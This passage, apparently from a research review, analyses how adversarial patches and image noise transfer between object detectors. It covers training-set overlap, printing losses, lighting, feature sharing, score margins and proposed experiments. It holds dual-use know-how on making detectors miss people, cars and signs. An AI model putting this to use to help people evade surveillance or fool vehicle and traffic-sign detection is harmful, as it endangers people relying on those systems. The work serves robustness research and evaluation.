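The VOC-trained detectors were likely weaker even without a patch. VOC is much smaller than COCO, so it provides far fewer training examples of people who are partly covered or in unusual poses. A grey patch might also have impaired a VOC-trained detector more. All the patches in these tests came from COCO. Distinguishing a weak victim from good transfer would have required a patch computed on a VOC-trained detector, which would supply the missing *W* in the corrected ratio.

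### The poster optimised on INRIA

For one of their ten printed posters, Wu and colleagues computed the patch on YOLOv2 with INRIA images instead of COCO images. This patch had impressive success rates on YOLOv2 but did not transfer as well to other detectors, which they call surprising.

The INRIA-made poster differs from the COCO-made one only in the images used for optimisation. The group tested both on the same detectors and photographed them in the same places. INRIA's whole pedestrians resemble the people holding the posters, which could explain the success on YOLOv2. COCO shows people cut off, seated, crowded and far away. A pattern that has to work on all of them may rely on features that more detectors respond to, whereas INRIA's narrower range leaves more room to exploit the peculiarities of one network.

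That explanation is a guess based on one poster of each kind, with 60 photographs of each. A second patch optimised on INRIA from a different random start might have transferred better. Thys and colleagues also optimised on INRIA and reported poor transfer to Faster R-CNN, but they had no patch optimised on COCO for comparison.

### A new detector or a new training set

*DPatch* is unusual in testing a change of detector and a change of dataset with the same two victims. Both had learned from VOC 2007, and the patch sat in the corner of VOC test images without covering the objects on purpose. The table gives mAP over the 20 classes:

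| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Victim's own, untargeted | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Computed on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Optimised with COCO | 28.00 | 24.34 |

Patches optimised on the other detector worked as well as the victim's own, in both directions. The patch optimised with COCO was about two thirds as effective as the victim's own. It lowered mAP by 47.1 points on Faster R-CNN, compared with 72.2 for the victim's own patch, and by 41.4 points on YOLO, compared with 65.7.

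Differences between the scores near zero mean little. Several classes have an AP of exactly 9.09, or one eleventh, which suggests that the evaluation used the older VOC method of averaging precision at eleven levels of recall. Under that method, a single correct box ranked first can give a class an AP of 9.09, which adds 0.45 to the mAP. The mAP of 0.00 for YOLO is also doubtful, because the 20 class scores in the same row average 3.4.

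The one-third loss is too large for such errors to explain, but its cause is unclear. *DPatch* says the patch was trained "using COCO" without naming the surrogate detector or its training data. If the surrogate was trained on COCO, both its training data and the optimisation images differed from the victim's training data. If it was one of the VOC-trained detectors, only the optimisation images differed. If the same COCO patch was used for both columns, the victim in at least one of them was also a different detector from the surrogate.

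*DPatch* also has no control, though a 40-by-40-pixel square in a corner should cover few objects. False boxes are the larger concern, because Labarbarie and colleagues found that a corner patch can ruin AP while the detector still finds nearly everyone, and the untargeted patches in *DPatch* could have produced false boxes in any class. Its figures therefore show that a patch optimised with COCO can badly disrupt a VOC-trained detector, but not how many real objects the patch made the detector miss.

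### Overlapping training data and whole-image attacks

Researchers have studied shared training data more directly with attacks that change every pixel slightly. Unlike patches, these attacks cannot be printed and held in front of a camera, but they let researchers test many more combinations of training sets.

An early example is *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), which calls transfer between training sets "cross-training transfer". It used two copies of one Faster R-CNN design, one trained on VOC 2007 and the other on VOC 2007 and 2012 combined. Perturbations computed on the copy with more data lowered the other's mAP from 58.70 to 13.14. Perturbations computed on the copy with less data lowered the other's mAP to 22.15. Most of the attack's effect transferred, but the larger training set contained the smaller one, so the experiment tested the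 effect of extra training data rather than transfer between unrelated datasets.

Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of shared training data in *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*. They trained several detectors built on Darknet, the kind of network behind YOLOv3, on training sets that shared different amounts of data, including none. They then attacked one model and measured the effect on both it and another. According to Bayer and colleagues, the more training data two models shared, the better the attack transferred.

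Their attack was TOG, short for targeted objectness gradient. It starts from an ordinary image *x* and alters it in small steps:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[\,x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L^*}{\partial x'_t}\right)\right]$$

Each step changes every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the attacker's loss *L\**. Π then brings any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back within that limit. Depending on the loss, the attack makes the detector miss objects, mislabel them or detect many that aren't there.

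Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, used the version that creates false objects, on pictures of ships. They took three public collections:

- **ABOships-PLUS**, 9,880 images filmed from a sightseeing boat, with mostly small vessels
- **SeaShips**, 31,455 images with mostly large ones
- **SMD-Plus**, an improved version of the Singapore Maritime Dataset, with vessels of all sizes

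The three collections can form seven training sets: each alone, each pair, and all three together. On each set, the group trained a larger and a smaller version of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, which gave 42 models. They used each model to attack all 42, for a total of 1,764 attacks. No attack changed a pixel value by more than 8 of 255 levels. They tested each attack on the victim model's own validation images and measured the share of its original mAP that the victim lost.

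This study is cleaner than most because the group merged every type of vessel into a single class, "maritime object". A mismatch between the surrogate's and victim's class lists therefore could not cause an attack to fail.

### How much the overlap mattered at sea

On average, the victim models lost only about 11% of their mAP to attacks computed on YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, even with the white-box attacks included.

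Manasut and colleagues mainly compare surrogates with each other and do not state how much sharing data helps overall, but it follows from their averages for surrogates trained on one collection. For each such surrogate, four of the seven training sets contain its collection and three do not. Over all victims, these surrogates caused an average loss of 9.41%. Over victims that shared no data with them, the averages were 2.23% for ABOships-PLUS, 6.39% for SeaShips and 7.37% for SMD-Plus, or 5.33% together. The average for victims that did share data must then be:

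$$\frac{7 \times 9.41 - 3 \times 5.33}{4} \approx 12.5\%$$

The attacks thus did more than twice as much damage when surrogate and victim shared a collection. White-box attacks inflate the 12.5% slightly, but they were only 18 of the 432 attacks behind that figure. Even if each had reduced the victim's mAP to zero, the other attacks would still average 8.7%.

ABOships-PLUS accounts for much of this gap. Patches made with surrogates trained on it caused a loss of about 22% on victims also trained on it and 2% on the others. The paper is inconsistent about which overall average belongs to which of the other two datasets. On either reading, patches from one of them did slightly better against victims trained on other datasets than against victims trained on the same one.

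A plausible cause of this unevenness is that some victims were easier to damage than others, rather than that they shared data with the surrogate. Victims trained on any mixture with ABOships-PLUS were the easiest to damage, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's small vessels blending into the background. Every victim that shares data with an ABOships-PLUS surrogate belongs to this group. Across all three collections, two thirds of the overlapping combinations had such a victim, compared with four ninths of the disjoint ones. Comparing two surrogates on the same victim, one that shares its training data and one that does not, would remove this problem.

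In the same study, surrogates trained on all three collections caused an average loss of 11.2%, significantly more than the 9.4% for those trained on one. When the surrogate and victim shared no training data, surrogates trained on two collections were not significantly better than those trained on one (p = 0.221). Manasut and colleagues infer that a larger training set helps mainly by raising the chance that it includes data the victim was also trained on. If so, it would be worthwhile for an attacker to guess which public collections the victim's engineers used.

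The choice of surrogate model also stopped mattering without shared data. With overlap, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were better surrogates than the small YOLOv3. Without it, the test found no significant difference between the six models (p = 0.761). When attacks remove only about 5% of mAP on average, however, there is little room for one surrogate to stand out. (The paper reports 1,332 attacks without overlap and 432 with it. These counts must be swapped, because only 12 of the 49 pairings of training sets have no collection in common, and each covers 36 attacks.)

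The p-values also deserve some caution, since all the attacks come from 42 models that the group trained once each, and an unusually good surrogate affects 42 results. The "disjoint" models all started from weights trained on COCO, so they were not completely separate. This shared training could have helped the attacks transfer, and detectors with no shared history might resist them even better.

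It is hard to tell from this experiment whether patches transfer because two models share training images or because their training images are similar. Two models trained on ABOships-PLUS share the same photographs, but they have also both been trained on the same kind of scene, small vessels seen from a boat on similar water. An attacker will rarely obtain a company's private photographs but can often collect similar ones. If similar images are enough for a patch to transfer, keeping the training images secret gives a camera's owner much less protection.

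### A clean test with printed patches

Little of this evidence comes from printed patches. The exception is the INRIA-made poster, but that test changed only the images used for optimisation, not the victims' training data. The signs that Lu and colleagues printed in 2017 transferred from a classifier trained on German road signs to YOLO, but the architecture, task and classes changed along with the images. Labarbarie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no published attack had combined strong contextual effects with robustness to lighting and geometry in a realistic physical test without full access to the victim model.

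Testing the effect of training data alone would require one architecture and two training sets with no images in common. Randomly splitting COCO's photographs of people in half would provide these sets, with the same classes, number of images and kinds of scene in each. The detectors would have to start from random weights, because shared pretrained weights would reintroduce common training data. Each half would also need at least two separately trained detectors, because new weights can weaken a patch even when the training data stay the same, as Wu and colleagues found with their retrained YOLOv3.

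The next step is to compute a patch on one copy from each half, using a third set of images for the optimisation. The researchers would print both patches at the same size, together with a grey poster and an upside-down version of each patch, and photograph the same people holding them in the same places. Running every photograph through all four detectors yields the corrected ratio for two kinds of victim: a copy trained on the surrogate's half and a copy trained on the other half. The cost of changing the training data is the difference:

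$$\text{loss from training data} = r_{\text{same half}} - r_{\text{other half}}$$

If the first ratio is 0.9 and the second is 0.6, the patch loses a tenth of its effect when the weights change and a further three tenths when the training images also change. Both ratios come from the same prints and photographs, so differences in lighting, paper or distance cannot explain the gap.

Sixty photographs per poster would be too few. By a standard calculation, reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 45% one requires about 170 independent photographs in each condition. Using the same photographs for every detector reduces that number, while taking several in one place increases it.

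Training the two detectors on random halves of COCO would show whether the patch depends on the exact images they share, but not how it performs against a victim trained on a different kind of scene, such as footage from a ceiling camera. To test that, the researchers could train another copy of the detector on such footage, matched for the number of people and label quality, and run their existing photographs through it. If the ratio stays about the same across the two halves of COCO but drops sharply on the ceiling-camera detector, then transfer depends more on similar scenes than on shared training images.

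## Why patches stop working on another model

When a printed patch fails on a new detector, the cause may be the printing, the switch from surrogate to victim detector, or both. Several groups have measured the loss from printing alone by keeping the detector fixed, and their results range from almost no loss to complete failure.

### From file to print on the same detector

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, computed patches for five objects, using YOLOv3 for one set and Faster R-CNN for another. They first applied each patch digitally. Then they printed it on an industrial printer, placed it on the object and photographed it from half a metre away. The table gives YOLOv3's confidence in each object:

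| Object | No patch | Pasted patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The pasted patches lowered average confidence by 0.41 and the printed ones by 0.08, so the printed patches had only about a fifth of the effect. The proportion was similar for Faster R-CNN, whose average confidence was 0.98 without a patch, 0.77 with a pasted one and 0.93 with a printed one.

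Almost all of the printed patches' effect on YOLOv3 came from the cup. With digital patches, the potted plant scored nearly the same as the cup, but its printed patch had no effect. The Faster R-CNN patches were weak even before printing. The lowest score with a pasted patch was 0.59, so at a detection threshold of 0.5 they would have hidden none of the five objects. The comparison also didn't include a plain card to measure the effect of covering alone.

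Biton and colleagues attribute the loss to inaccurate printed colours and camera noise. They found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but this counts even the smallest change. Two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78% of pixels. The largest single-pixel change averaged 221 levels for the prints and 75 between the photographs. This suggests that printing altered the image more than noise did, although a slightly misaligned edge could also produce a large maximum.

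Wu and colleagues found that their posters worked less well than pasted patches, and they blame the camera more than the printer. To investigate, they made "paper dolls" by printing 20 COCO photographs, laying separately printed patches on the people in them, and photographing the result. Against YOLOv2, the dolls did only slightly better than the full-size posters. Since the dolls used COCO scenes, a change of scene probably explains little of the posters' weaker performance on YOLOv2.

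The printouts looked faithful to the files, so the group believes that most of the loss comes from pixelation, compression and the camera's processing. The doll experiment doesn't establish this, because other causes are possible. The group had also suggested that artefacts at the edge of a pasted patch might help digital attacks. Paper patches lack those artefacts on both dolls and posters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing them from the effect of the camera. It also can't rule out the printer as a cause. Scanning a printed patch and pasting the scan into the original photographs would help separate the effect of the printed colours from the effects of the camera.

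### Printed patches seen from above

Printing need not weaken a patch much. Du and colleagues computed patches on a YOLOv3 car detector and filmed the printed versions from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone. One design went on the car's roof, and the other consisted of three strips on the ground around the car. The table shows how far they lowered the detector's objectness score:

| Patch and place | Random pattern, pasted | Computed pattern, pasted | Computed pattern, printed |
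|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Around the car, side street | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the side street, the printed roof patch worked about as well as the pasted one. The conditions there were favourable, because the group had optimised the patch on photographs of that street, at roughly the size of the print. The figures for printed patches come from only two or three cars in each place, and the formulas for pasted and printed patches differ slightly, so small differences mean little.

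Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that the strips lost more because their effect depends on exact placement against the background, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. This is a conjecture about the same printed results, which they take from Du and colleagues. They did not test it in a second physical experiment.

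In their new digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered mAP from 56.22 to 20.01, and the computed patch lowered it to 5.98. Covering the roof therefore accounts for over 70% of the computed patch's effect. Without a printed random pattern as a control, it is unclear how much of the patch's effect on the street came from covering the cars.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) computed patches on four versions of Faster R-CNN, put prints on a Jeep's roof or on the ground, and filmed them from a drone in the California desert. They found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. The patches did work when pasted into the desert images, and close-up phone photographs of the prints produced many false detections.

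All four models ran on every image, including the model used to compute each patch. The patches failed even on the models used to compute them. If the group had tested only other models, the result would have looked like a complete failure to transfer.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that a mismatch in scale made their printed patches fail. One patch was 160 pixels wide, which corresponds to 48 metres of ground in the satellite images used to compute it, but the print was 1.2 metres wide. In a digital example, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. The group optimised only one patch with random changes in size, from half to double, but it did no better than the others.

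### Light and viewing angle

*REAP* helps to separate the effects of light and angle, because it uses rendered patches instead of prints. The benchmark has 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs. For each one, software estimates the sign's angle and lighting and applies them to the patch. The lighting adjustment is

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

where *P* is the original patch, α changes its contrast and β its brightness. If α is 0.5, the differences between the patch's colours are halved.

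The researchers compared their results on these signs with those from a simpler kind of test, common in earlier papers, that places one drawing of each type of sign on random backgrounds. In both tests, they attacked the detector they had used to compute the patch. A 10-by-10-inch patch made Faster R-CNN miss or misclassify 73.1% of the drawn signs and 39.2% of the realistic ones. The rates for YOLOF, a one-stage detector, were 88.6% and 38.9%. Without patches, each detector missed nearly the same share of signs in both tests, so harder photographs don't explain the gap.

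Lighting mattered more than geometry. Removing the lighting adjustment raised the attack's success rate by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. Viewing angle may not explain the rest of the gap, because the simple test also let the attacker optimise the patch on the exact drawing used for testing. The researchers checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs, with and without a real patch, but *REAP* does not measure how much printer colours or camera compression weaken the attack.

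Shade did not consistently weaken the patches that Du and colleagues printed. On the side street, the roof patch lowered one stationary car's score by 75% in both sun and shade, and another's by 72% in sun and 80% in shade. Lighting can evidently weaken a patch, but how much depends on the patch and the scene.

### Candidate boxes that escape the patch

One explanation for the further loss on a new model is that the attacker has not optimised the patch to suppress that model's candidate boxes, which are different and often more numerous. At least one of these boxes is therefore likely to stay above the threshold, and a detector needs only one suitable box to report an object.

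If *n* boxes overlap a person and each has an independent probability *q* of escaping the patch, the probability that at least one escapes is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With *q* at 0.1%, this probability is 63% for 1,000 boxes and almost 100% for 10,000. But the boxes are not independent, because neighbouring boxes use much of the same image information. A pattern that suppresses one will often suppress the others too. Wu and colleagues published maps of YOLOv2's objectness scores that show whole areas on a person suppressed together.

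The group used the large number of boxes to explain why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. Its own results are evidence against using the number of boxes to explain the difference between two detectors as well. At the group's image size of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv2 has 2,000 candidate boxes, about a tenth of the number in the original Faster R-CNN. Yet the pasted YOLOv2 patch worked as well on two versions of Faster R-CNN as the patches computed on those versions.

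Surviving boxes also can't explain why some creation patches transfer poorly. These patches need only one false detection to succeed, so extra candidate boxes should help them. But when Braunegg and colleagues pasted RetinaNet patches into images, the targeted rate was far lower on Faster R-CNN than on RetinaNet, even though Faster R-CNN's own patches fooled it half the time.

Candidate boxes may still matter when a hiding patch is already weak, because the detector finds the person if even one box scores high. Where the detector places its boxes could matter too, but no one has tested the box-shift argument that Lu and colleagues made about the 2017 stop signs.

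### Features that the victim does not share

A patch may also fail on another model because the two networks compute different features from an image, such as responses to edges, textures and parts of objects. The optimisation changes the patch in whatever way lowers the loss on the surrogate, and a single-model loss does not favour features that other networks also use. If the patch relies on features peculiar to the surrogate, it will have little effect on a victim without them.

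Wu and colleagues' upside-down poster worked poorly, so the effect depends on more than a busy pattern. This supports part of the argument, but it does not show that the relevant features are specific to YOLOv2. Several detectors could be sensitive to the upright pattern because they all learned mostly from upright people.

Of the four detectors' patches, only YOLOv3's became much weaker on retrained copies with different weights. For the other three, this rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that a patch depends on the exact weights of one network. Any peculiar features these patches rely on must come from the detector's design or training.

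The closest test of shared features uses faint noise over the whole image instead of patches. Ding and colleagues attacked detectors with known backbones on 2,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, all resized to 800 by 800 pixels. One of their comparison attacks was TOG, which works on a detector's output, combined with two techniques meant to improve transfer. The next table gives the share of its clean mAP that each victim kept, so a lower percentage means better transfer:

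| Surrogate and backbone | Victims with a ResNet backbone | Victims with other backbones |
|---|---|---|
| VFNet, ResNet-50 | 7–27% | 54–57% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 4–9% | 33–47% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin | 16–22% | 24–25% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 55–60% | 55–68% |

The attack transferred much better from the two surrogates with ResNet backbones to other ResNet detectors than to detectors with different backbones, even when the ResNet victims produced boxes differently from the surrogates. These victims included DETR, which predicts boxes with a transformer, and FCOS, which has no preset candidate boxes. This result fits an explanation based on shared features far better than one based on candidate boxes.

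Noise can also transfer between detectors with different backbones. Noise computed on Mask R-CNN with Swin, a transformer backbone, transferred well to every other detector, while noise computed on YOLOv3 transferred poorly to all the others. Optimising noise on some surrogates may therefore target features that many networks use. The surrogate's accuracy could also contribute, since YOLOv3 had the lowest clean mAP of the eight detectors.

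In *TransRPN*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2021) attacked shared features more directly. They computed whole-image noise to disturb the intermediate features of a region proposal network, the part of Faster R-CNN that suggests boxes. Noise computed on a network with a VGG16 backbone lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 0.37 to 0.04, while random noise lowered it only to 0.35. YOLOv2 had a different backbone, MobileNet, and no separate proposal stage.

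The same noise also lowered the mAP of SSD from 0.41 to 0.06 with a VGG16 backbone, from 0.42 to 0.16 with ResNet-50, and from 0.34 to 0.11 with MobileNet. The VGG16 version, which shared the surrogate's backbone, lost the most. Li and colleagues believe that proposal networks share properties with SSD and YOLO. The results are consistent with that, but a drop in mAP does not show which features the networks share.

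The evidence that a shared backbone helps an attack transfer is weaker for printed patterns than for faint noise over the whole image. In Chen and colleagues' stop-sign photographs, the "person" print worked far better on an SSD with a different backbone from the surrogate's than on one with the same backbone. A visible pattern on one object may rely on different features from faint noise, so results for one cannot settle whether the backbone matters for the other.

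### Image resolution and patch scale

Switching detectors can also change the size of the patch in the image that reaches the network. Suppose the attacker computes a pattern that works only when it is 80 to 120 pixels wide. The surrogate shrinks the camera image so that the patch is 100 pixels wide, but the victim shrinks the image further, so that the patch is only 50 pixels wide. The patch then fails on the victim, even if it would fool both networks at 100 pixels.

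In the resizing example from Hartnett and colleagues, a small change in size was enough to disable a patch, even though the detector stayed the same. Scale alone can therefore cause a failure that looks like poor transfer. But they illustrate the effect with one image, and most of their patches had not been optimised for a range of sizes.

Patches optimised on people at many distances can tolerate large changes in image resolution. Wu and colleagues optimised patches against Faster R-CNN, then tested them on images about three times as wide. When pasted into these images, the patches still lowered Faster R-CNN's AP far more than a grey patch did. They had a weaker effect on YOLO, which could still be partly due to the difference in resolution.

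Patch scale explains some differences between victim models better than others. SSD often misses small objects, so a small creation patch may fail on it whatever the pattern. Scale is a less convincing explanation for why Niederhut's shirts failed on Faster R-CNN, because the wearer stood only two metres away and the pattern repeated all over the shirt. The pattern's fine details could still have been the wrong size for that detector.

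Researchers could easily test this by running the same photographs through one victim model at several input sizes, with a grey print for comparison. If the patch started to work when its width in pixels matched its width on the surrogate, resolution would be a major cause of the failure. If the patch failed at every size, something else would have to be the cause.

### Shared training photographs

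Two detectors with different designs may come to rely on similar features if they are trained on the same photographs. A patch that exploits those features should then work on both, but less well on a detector trained on different photographs.

Manasut and colleagues' ship experiment supports this for whole-image attacks, but it could not separate the effect of shared photographs from the effect of similar scenes.

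The patch results are less clear. *DPatch* does not identify the surrogate's training data. Wu and colleagues made their patches with COCO, but the patches worked better against detectors trained on VOC than against those trained on COCO, perhaps because the VOC-trained detectors were weaker.

Many transfer failures occur between detectors trained on the same photographs, so differences in training data cannot explain them. The three APRICOT surrogates and the eight detectors in Chen and colleagues' stop-sign test were all trained on COCO, yet success rates varied widely. Shared training data may help a patch transfer but clearly does not guarantee it.

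### A smaller margin below the threshold

The last explanation is that changing the model and printing the patch both weaken its effect. A hiding patch must push the detector's score below a threshold. If a transferred patch lowers the score less than a patch trained on the target detector would, it keeps the score below the threshold by a smaller margin. Printing, distance and poor light weaken both patches, so the transferred one stops working first.

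Let *s* be the object's score without a patch, *e* the amount by which the pasted patch lowers it, *k* the fraction of that effect left after printing and photographing, and τ the threshold. The patch hides the object when

$$s-ke<\tau, \quad \text{or} \quad k>\frac{s-\tau}{e}$$

Suppose a detector gives a person a raw score of 4 and the detection threshold is 0. A patch trained on that detector lowers the score by 10, and a patch transferred from another detector lowers it by 5. Both hide the person in the digital test. In print, the first patch needs to keep 40% of its effect to work, and the transferred patch needs to keep 80%. If both keep 60%, the final scores are −2 and 1, so the transferred patch fails to hide the person even though it has half the effect of the first.

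A printed patch can leave a detector's scores close to its detection threshold. In the aerial tests by Du and colleagues, printed roof patches lowered the objectness scores of two parked cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss both cars, and one with a threshold of 0.3 would find both. This was a white-box test, and a weaker, transferred patch could easily leave the scores above 0.5, where either detector would find the cars.

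Moving outdoors weakened the patterns more on the victim than on the surrogate in Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign results and in most of Zhao and colleagues' hiding-patch results, which fits this explanation. However, street scenes may also make a detector more likely to report a stop sign, which would raise *s* instead of lowering *k*.

APRICOT cannot settle whether printing removes weaker effects first, because the photographed patches were usually much smaller than the pasted ones. At similar sizes, printing did not clearly lower the targeted success rates of the Faster R-CNN patches.

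Some results suggest that margin alone doesn't explain these failures. In the test by Biton and colleagues, YOLOv3's scores for the cup and the potted plant were almost identical with pasted patches, at 0.24 and 0.25. With printed patches, they rose to 0.58 and 0.87, so two patches with nearly the same margin lost different amounts of their effect. Niederhut's YOLO shirts also failed on Faster R-CNN, whose average confidence stayed far above the detection threshold.

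The explanation is also incomplete because it assumes that the transferred patch has a weaker effect to begin with. Something else, such as unshared features or a different resolution, must cause this.

### Testing features and gradients directly

Most of the evidence for shared features comes from the damage an attack does to other detectors. A more direct test would compare the gradients that shape the patch. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the patch's pixels and $g_V$ the gradient of the victim's loss, both averaged over the same images. A small optimisation step of size η on the surrogate changes the victim's loss by approximately

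$$\Delta L_V \approx -\eta\, g_V \cdot g_S = -\eta\,\lVert g_V\rVert\,\lVert g_S\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is close to 1, a step that strengthens the patch on the surrogate also strengthens it on the victim. If the cosine is 0, the step has almost no effect on the victim, and if it is negative, the step weakens the patch there. The approximation holds only for small steps, so researchers would have to measure the cosine repeatedly during the optimisation.

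A low cosine similarity could result from a difference in resolution or in features. Repeating the measurement at several image sizes would help separate the two. Comparing victim detectors with the same backbone but different box designs would then show whether the backbone matters more than the candidate boxes.

Ding and colleagues show an example in which noise computed on Faster R-CNN suppresses strong responses to objects in the backbone features of both that surrogate and another detector. This comes close to a feature test. An equivalent test for printed patches would record these responses and the raw scores for the same photographs of a computed print and a grey one.

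Comparing raw scores would also test the margin explanation. If it is right, a transferred print should substantially lower the victim detector's score for the person even when the person is still detected, and the score should fall below the detection threshold as the camera moves away or the light changes. If the score is hardly lower than with a grey print even at close range, the pattern has not usefully transferred.

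### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported cause of a patch's initial loss of effectiveness on a new model is that the two models rely on different features. The upside-down poster shows that the computed pattern matters, and the whole-image attacks show that a detector's backbone can matter more than how it makes its boxes. However, the evidence does not support the claim that printed patches generally transfer between detectors that share a backbone.

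**The smaller margin** is the best available explanation for why a pasted patch can lower another detector's AP while its printed version fails to hide anyone. It also fits most of the outdoor stop-sign results, but it remains an inference from success rates because the stop-sign tests did not track the surrogate's and victim's raw scores on the same photographs.

Differences in training data have some experimental support as an explanation, but mainly from work on whole-image noise, and they cannot explain failures between detectors that were all trained on COCO. Differences in resolution and scale are a slightly weaker general explanation. A change of scale can make a patch fail even on the surrogate it was optimized against, but the comparisons between detectors also changed other things.

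The explanation that some candidate boxes escape the patch has the weakest support. It correctly explains why hiding an object is difficult, but not why creation patches lose their effect or why the pasted YOLOv2 patch worked so well on Faster R-CNN.

Several narrower explanations are still untested. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the camera causes most of the loss in print, Hartnett and colleagues that scale caused the failure in the desert, and Woo and Lee that patches around a car suffer mainly from inexact placement. Du and colleagues repeat another untested explanation, for YOLOv3's supposed resistance to YOLOv2 patches. Testing each explanation would require an experiment that changes only the supposed cause.
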